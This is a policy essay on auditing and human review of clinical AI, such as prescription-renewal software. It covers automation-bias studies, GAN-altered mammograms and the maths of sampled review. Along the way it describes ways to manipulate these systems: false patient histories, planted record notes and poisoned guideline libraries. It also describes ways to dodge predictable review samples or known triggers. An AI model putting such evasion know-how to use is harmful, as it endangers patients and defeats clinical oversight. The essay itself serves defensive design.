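The argument for requiring audits is mainly about incentives. The vendor pays for an audit, while patients suffer most of the harm from a missed flaw. Buyers can't easily tell a secure algorithm from an insecure one, so a vendor that spends more on security may lose the sale to a cheaper rival. Current requirements mostly describe good processes, which a company can follow without having anyone seriously try to manipulate its model's decisions.

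Cost is a fair objection. HHS estimated that its HIPAA proposal would cost about $9 billion in the first year and roughly $6 billion in each of the next four, according to Coalfire's *The HIPAA Security Rule Update Is Delayed to July 2027*, and hospitals were among those that complained. But those figures cover a broad overhaul of security, so they are of little use for estimating the price of testing one algorithm.

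The cost of testing depends heavily on who has to do it. Suppose a thorough audit costs $200,000 and 400 hospitals use the product. A single audit commissioned by the vendor would cost $500 per hospital, while separate audits by every hospital would cost $80 million in total, mostly for the same work. Each hospital would still need to do the much smaller job of checking its own connections and settings. A start-up with three customers would struggle to pay for even one audit, so the requirement should depend on what the software may do without approval. The automated tests could be enough if a clinician reviews every suggestion the tool makes.

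The objection about false assurance is harder to answer. A hospital that sees an official "pass" may reduce human review, which would leave patients worse off than if nobody had tested the software. Vendors may also prepare specifically for the test if it is fixed. In Eniolade's study, the developer had hardened the best-scoring models against the same type of attack that the audit used.

The law could avoid some of this by requiring the test without a certificate. The auditor could choose and adapt some of the attacks, and the vendor would have to publish the success rate for each one. Hospitals would then have to read several numbers instead of checking for a certificate, and some wouldn't bother. That still seems better than the present arrangement, since most hospitals now get no numbers at all.

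Public bodies can require independent attack tests without waiting for legislation. Utah could amend its agreement to require one before any pilot ends advance review of renewals, and CMS could include the same requirement in its next WISeR contracts.

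## Designing human review that can catch a manipulated decision

Having a clinician review an algorithm's decisions does not by itself stop an attack. Suppose a patient who has begun to bleed wants more apixaban, a blood thinner, and tells a renewal service that there has been no bleeding. The software approves the request and a physician opens the case. To catch the lie, the physician needs evidence that didn't come from the patient, such as a recent blood count, and some reason to doubt a case that looks just like the previous two hundred. The physician also needs time to read the evidence, the skill to see that falling hemoglobin may mean bleeding, and the authority to stop the renewal before the pharmacy fills it.

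The attack can succeed if any one of these is missing. A physician who has plenty of time but sees only a summary of the patient's answers will probably still approve the renewal. A physician who sees the blood count a week after the patient collected the tablets can only phone and ask the patient to stop taking them.

Reviewers also have less power to correct a decision if rejected cases go back to the software. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) tested what clinical AI systems did after an objection to one of their errors. In cases from one hospital, the systems fixed the error by the next checkpoint 26% of the time after a bare rejection and 24% of the time with no objection. A detailed correction worked 74% of the time, but a new and potentially harmful problem followed in 28% of cases, compared with 19% after a bare rejection. The study tested ordinary errors. After an attack, the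 false note that misled the software would still be in the record, so a suspicious reviewer should be able to remove the case from the software's control.

### Signing without opening the file

Cigna's PxDx system is the best-documented case of a review that reportedly existed in name only. Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica. That adds up to about 100 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time over the same two months.

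Former employees said that Cigna's doctors also did not see patients' records, so even a suspicious doctor had nothing to compare with the computer's output. Cigna sent the doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, which would not have encouraged them to slow down. One patient, himself a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld it. Seven months after the patient had the test, an outside doctor who read the medical record found it justified.

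Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. Members have since sued, and The Hospitalist reports that Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

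Nobody has suggested that an outsider tampered with PxDx. But if someone had added a false entry to its list of mismatches, doctors who saw only the output could not have noticed. Appeals would have been the remaining check, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to file one. Even that rate might have been enough to expose the false entry. In 2014 the company estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year. A false entry on that scale would lead to about 890 appeals a year, which would be hard to miss if anyone counted appeals by procedure.

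### How wrong advice changes a clinician's mind

Clinicians who do open the file are still prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists were shown suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

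The radiologists, whatever their experience, gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. Its 30% error rate was also far higher than a hospital would tolerate, which could make the result look too bad or too good. Readers who saw so many wrong suggestions had more reason to be suspicious than a radiologist whose software is nearly always right.

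Experience may protect people from AI errors better on some tasks than on others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

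Written advice from language models poses a similar problem. A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered advice, while the other half could consult advice in which the researchers had planted errors on three of the six cases.

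The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If these scores average all six cases, as they appear to, the gap on the three flawed cases was probably about twice as large. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

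A warning can recover some of this. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The errors were apparently only in the advice, so the three models worked from accurate case descriptions. If an attacker had put a false note in the patient's record, all three would have received it, and the light might still have been green.

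Citations have a similar weakness. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that finds and cites sources for its answers. For each question, 46 dermatology physicians first answered alone, then saw the system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the system's help, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

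The 48 cases in which the physician started out right and the system was wrong matter most for security. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they judged that no source supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when at least one source seemed to support it. The numbers are small and the sources were not randomly assigned, but the results suggest that someone who could plant a false guideline in the system's library would mislead the reviewer as well as the software.

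Dratsch's suggestions include showing how confident the AI is in each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). This could backfire under attack, since the image classifiers that Finlayson and his co-authors attacked were fully confident in their wrong answers. Showing explanations carries a similar risk, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

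### Radiologists looking for altered mammograms

All of these studies tested wrong advice about genuine patient data. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) instead altered the data, using generative adversarial networks to add cancerous tissue to normal mammograms and remove it from others. The altered versions fooled a diagnostic model on 69% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Removal worked on 42 of 44 images and addition on 209 of 319.

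Five breast radiologists looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and said whether each was real. They then studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two, before taking a second test with 440 new images.

| Years in breast imaging | Altered images caught, before and after teaching | Genuine images accepted, before and after teaching | Seconds per image, first test |
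|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% | 8 |
| 13 | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% | 14 |
| 12 | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% | 8 |
| 7 | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% | 7 |
| Less than 1 | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% | 19 |

On average, teaching raised the share of altered images caught from 46% to 49% and lowered the share of genuine images accepted from 83% to 78%. The radiologist with 13 years' experience caught more altered images afterwards but stopped accepting half of the genuine ones. Neither seniority nor time spent explains who did well. The best reader was the fastest, and the two slowest had the lowest overall accuracy.

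The test was easier than real life in one important way, because the radiologists were looking for fakes and half the images were fake. Even the best of them rejected about 6% of genuine images, which would mean 6,000 false alarms in 100,000 mammograms. The radiologists in the CT-GAN study, who at first didn't know that anyone had altered the scans, were nearly always fooled. The mammogram test was also harder than real life, because the radiologists had no earlier mammograms or medical history to compare and the images had reduced resolution.

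It seems unwise to rely on a radiologist's eye to detect altered images without an earlier or repeat scan for comparison.

### What a 5% sample catches

Under sampled review, an altered decision escapes if nobody selects it, or if the reviewer selects it and sees nothing wrong. Let s be the share of decisions reviewed at random and r the share of altered decisions that a reviewer recognizes. If an attacker alters n decisions, the chance of catching at least one is:

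1 − (1 − s × r)ⁿ

If a reviewer samples 5% of decisions and recognizes 70% of the altered ones in the sample, the chance of catching any one altered decision is 0.05 × 0.70, or 3.5%. If the attacker alters 20 decisions, the chance of catching at least one is about 51%. The table shows how many altered decisions are needed for that chance to reach 90%. The table's two recognition rates are roughly the best and worst from the first mammogram test.

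| Share reviewed | Reviewer recognizes 70% | Reviewer recognizes 29% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65 | 158 |
| 10% | 32 | 79 |
| 100% | 2 | 7 |

If reviewers sample 5% of decisions and recognize 70% of the altered ones they see, an average of about 28 altered decisions go through before they catch the first. Sampling can therefore expose a fraud repeated many times, but it offers almost no protection to a single patient whom an attacker wants to harm.

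A reviewer who catches a manipulated decision but takes it for an honest mistake would correct only that prescription, and the other 27 patients would keep taking theirs. The review form should have a separate option for "this information may be false", and choosing it should start a search for similar cases.

The calculation assumes that the attacker can't predict the sample. If a service reviews only requests that arrive on Mondays, an attacker who notices can send theirs on Tuesdays, and the chance of a catch falls from 3.5% to zero, however many they send. A fixed number of reviews, such as WISeR's limit of ten claims for an exempt clinic, is also easy to exploit, because each false claim is less likely to be reviewed when the clinic files more honest ones. Each claim has at most a 5% chance of review if the clinic files 200, but at most 1% if it files 1,000.

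An insider at the vendor could make the software behave well on the cases it marks for review. So someone outside the vendor should choose the cases at random, and only after the decisions are final. The sample should come from the pharmacies' list of orders, because the vendor's log may leave some out.

Retrospective review may also come too late. If physicians in the last phase of Utah's pilot did all their reviews at the end of the month, a patient whose renewal went out on the first day would have finished a 30-day supply, or a third of a 90-day one. Spreading the reviews over the month takes the same number of hours and shortens the delay to a day or so, though that would still be too slow to protect a patient on an insulin pump.

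### What each design costs in time

Suppose a renewal service handles 1,000 requests a month, 100 of them for high-risk drugs such as blood thinners, and a proper review takes five minutes. The five minutes is a guess, but *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports a similar figure. Clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The hours below are based on that guess, except for the figure for recording a judgment first, which comes from a trial.

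| Design | Added time per month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review of every request before action | 83 hours | Reviewers get tired and start to trust the software |
| Random 5% sample | 4 hours | Catches campaigns, not single attacks |
| Clinician's judgment recorded first, within that sample | About 1 hour | No help if the evidence itself is false |
| Sample weighted toward high-risk drugs | None, if the total stays the same | Less protection for everyone else |
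| Ten planted test cases | 50 minutes, plus writing them | Shows only how reviewers handle the tricks someone thought of |
| Pharmacist refusal, 20 times a month | 2–3 hours of phone calls | The pharmacist may not have the laboratory results |
| Second approver for the 100 high-risk requests | 8 hours | Both may read the same false record |

In **judgment-first review**, the clinician reads the case and records a decision before seeing the algorithm's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared this order with its opposite in a randomized trial of 70 US physicians. Those who judged first took 688 seconds per case and those who saw the AI first took 631, a difference of 57 seconds that could be due to chance. Excluding the six physicians who didn't follow the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds.

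Accuracy was 82% for physicians who judged first and 85% for those who saw the AI's output first, again not a significant difference. Physicians who saw the AI's output first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. This is a fair argument against having physicians judge first in ordinary use. But the AI scored close to 90% alone on these cases, and nobody had tampered with it. If someone had, the physicians who deferred to it most would presumably have done worst.

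The trial also found that the physicians' answers influenced the AI. Physicians who judged the case first then pasted their answers into the AI, which had instructions to analyze the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Software that checks a human's work shouldn't see that work before doing its own analysis.

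Hospitals can also use recorded judgments to count how often clinician and model are wrong on the same case, as Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5%, the model in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. That is about twice the 0.71% expected if the errors were independent, so these clinicians would catch fewer of the model's errors than their overall accuracy suggests. A hospital could run the same count on manipulated cases, where the overlap might be much larger because an attacker would look for cases that fool both.

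Amoei and colleagues would send a case to an independent second clinician when the first disagrees with the model. This seems right for security too, though an attacker might cause disagreements to overload the second clinician.

Reviewers need the laboratory's own result and the pharmacy's own record, because a summary can mislead by leaving something out. A manipulated summary that omits last week's hospital stay, for example, would still look complete. *For the record* reports that human review reduced the share of dictated notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

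Reviewers may do better if they answer narrow questions from the source, such as "when was the last kidney test, and what was the result?", before they see any conclusion. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested something similar outside medicine. When people saw the AI's suggestions directly, 61% adopted them even on questions where the AI was wrong. People who answered smaller subtasks without seeing the AI's answer showed less sign of this. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), also outside medicine, people checking facts received help that included search results and a list of evidence. With this help, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% when the AI's verdict was correct and did not significantly change when it was wrong.

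If a service can review 100 of its 1,000 monthly requests, and reviewers recognize 70% of the altered decisions they see, a purely random sample gives a 7% chance of catching any one altered decision. The service could instead weight the sample by risk, reviewing 60 of the 100 requests for high-risk drugs and 40 of the other 900. The chance of a catch would then rise to 42% for the high-risk drugs and fall to 3% for the rest. For an attacker seeking blood thinners, which are high-risk, the chance of being caught at least once would reach 90% after five attempts instead of 32.

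Amoei and colleagues go further and would have reviewers check only cases that meet a trigger, such as an unsupported citation or an unusual illness, rather than a fixed share of all cases. This is probably an efficient way to catch honest errors, but an attacker who knows the triggers can avoid them, so some reviews should stay random.

Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert, and a renewal service could similarly plant invented patients among its real cases. Reviewers who know that some of this month's cases are invented have a reason to be suspicious of every case. The service can also estimate the share of planted cases that reviewers catch, though a precise estimate takes many cases. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%.

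A pharmacist may know what else the patient takes and can refuse to dispense the drug, which makes pharmacists one of the few human checks in Utah's pilot that would remain before every dose. The patient's regular doctor often knows more, but Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) reports that the service leaves it to patients to tell their doctors about a renewal. The service does send the refill to Surescripts, where a doctor who looks can find it. An automatic message to the original prescriber would cost almost nothing. Some doctors would ignore it and others would resent the extra message, but a doctor who had recently stopped the drug would probably call.

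Banks and nuclear sites have long required two people to approve their most dangerous actions. If two reviewers each miss 30% of altered decisions independently, both will miss 9%. But if half of each reviewer's misses are cases that nobody could recognize from the data on the screen, both will miss about 18%. The second approver should therefore check the decision against a different data source, without knowing what the first decided.

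This design suits changes to the system better than individual prescriptions. Adding a drug to the approved list, loosening an escalation rule or raising a pump's maximum dose might happen a few times a month, so having a second person spend half an hour on each change would add little work. It would also stop an insider from changing the rules alone.

The time that automation saves, which has to cover this review, may be small. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per message, and warns that the mental effort of reviewing them may offset the gain. A company that promises both large savings and careful review of every decision should have to show its figures.

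### Whether human renewals are any safer

The best argument against demanding more review is that doctors don't do much of it themselves, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argues in its May 2026 memorandum. In primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little attention to each patient's recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for people whose records they can't see. Most states let a pharmacist continue a non-controlled drug when the prescriber can't be reached, and Utah allows a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed. Requiring Doctronic to get full records would therefore hold it to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

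The memorandum adds that delay can also harm patients. It cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Extra review could do more harm than the attacks it prevented if it made patients give up on renewals.

The Office concedes that national data on how carefully clinicians review each renewal are limited, and that the comparison with emergency departments and pharmacies is "not a complete defense". Those settings offer a conversation, an examination or a pharmacist's memory of the patient. The Office also acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

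The comparison is largely persuasive about ordinary safety. If the usual human check is a two-second click, software that asks eight sets of questions may well be an improvement. But the comparison doesn't settle whether the software is secure against manipulation, even if it is as accurate as the doctors. Suppose both wrongly approve 1% of ordinary requests, and someone discovers a false history that gets past one doctor in ten but gets past the software every time. If 200 patients use it, about 20 would get the drug from doctors, while all 200 would get it from the software. Accuracy figures collected before the trick spread would show no difference.

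A 5% sample would almost certainly catch at least one of those 200, so the service could close the gap if the reviewer realized what was happening. The sample would directly catch only about seven of them, though.

A fair test would randomly assign manipulated refill requests to an ordinary refill queue, to the algorithm with sampled review, or to the algorithm with a physician's review before action. Medical practices could agree to receive requests from invented patients without knowing when, and software would block the prescriptions before they reached a pharmacy. Researchers would count how many unsafe renewals each arrangement approved, how many honest patients it turned away, and how long it took. About 90 manipulated requests per group would usually be enough to tell an attack success rate of 30% from one of 50%.

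The researchers would then let the attackers study the results and try again. If the attackers' success rate rose from 30% to 80% against the algorithm but stayed at 50% against the doctors, researchers who stopped after the first round would have wrongly concluded that the algorithm was more secure. No one appears to have run such a trial.

The memorandum's proposals for riskier drugs would somewhat improve review. The Office would remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. For apixaban and similar drugs, it wants a screening questionnaire about bleeding before each refill, current laboratory values on file, and a visit to a physician at about 90 days. The questionnaire would help an honest patient who hadn't realized that dark stools can be a sign of bleeding. Someone determined to get the drug would answer no to every question, so the safeguards for that patient would be the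 blood test and the visit.
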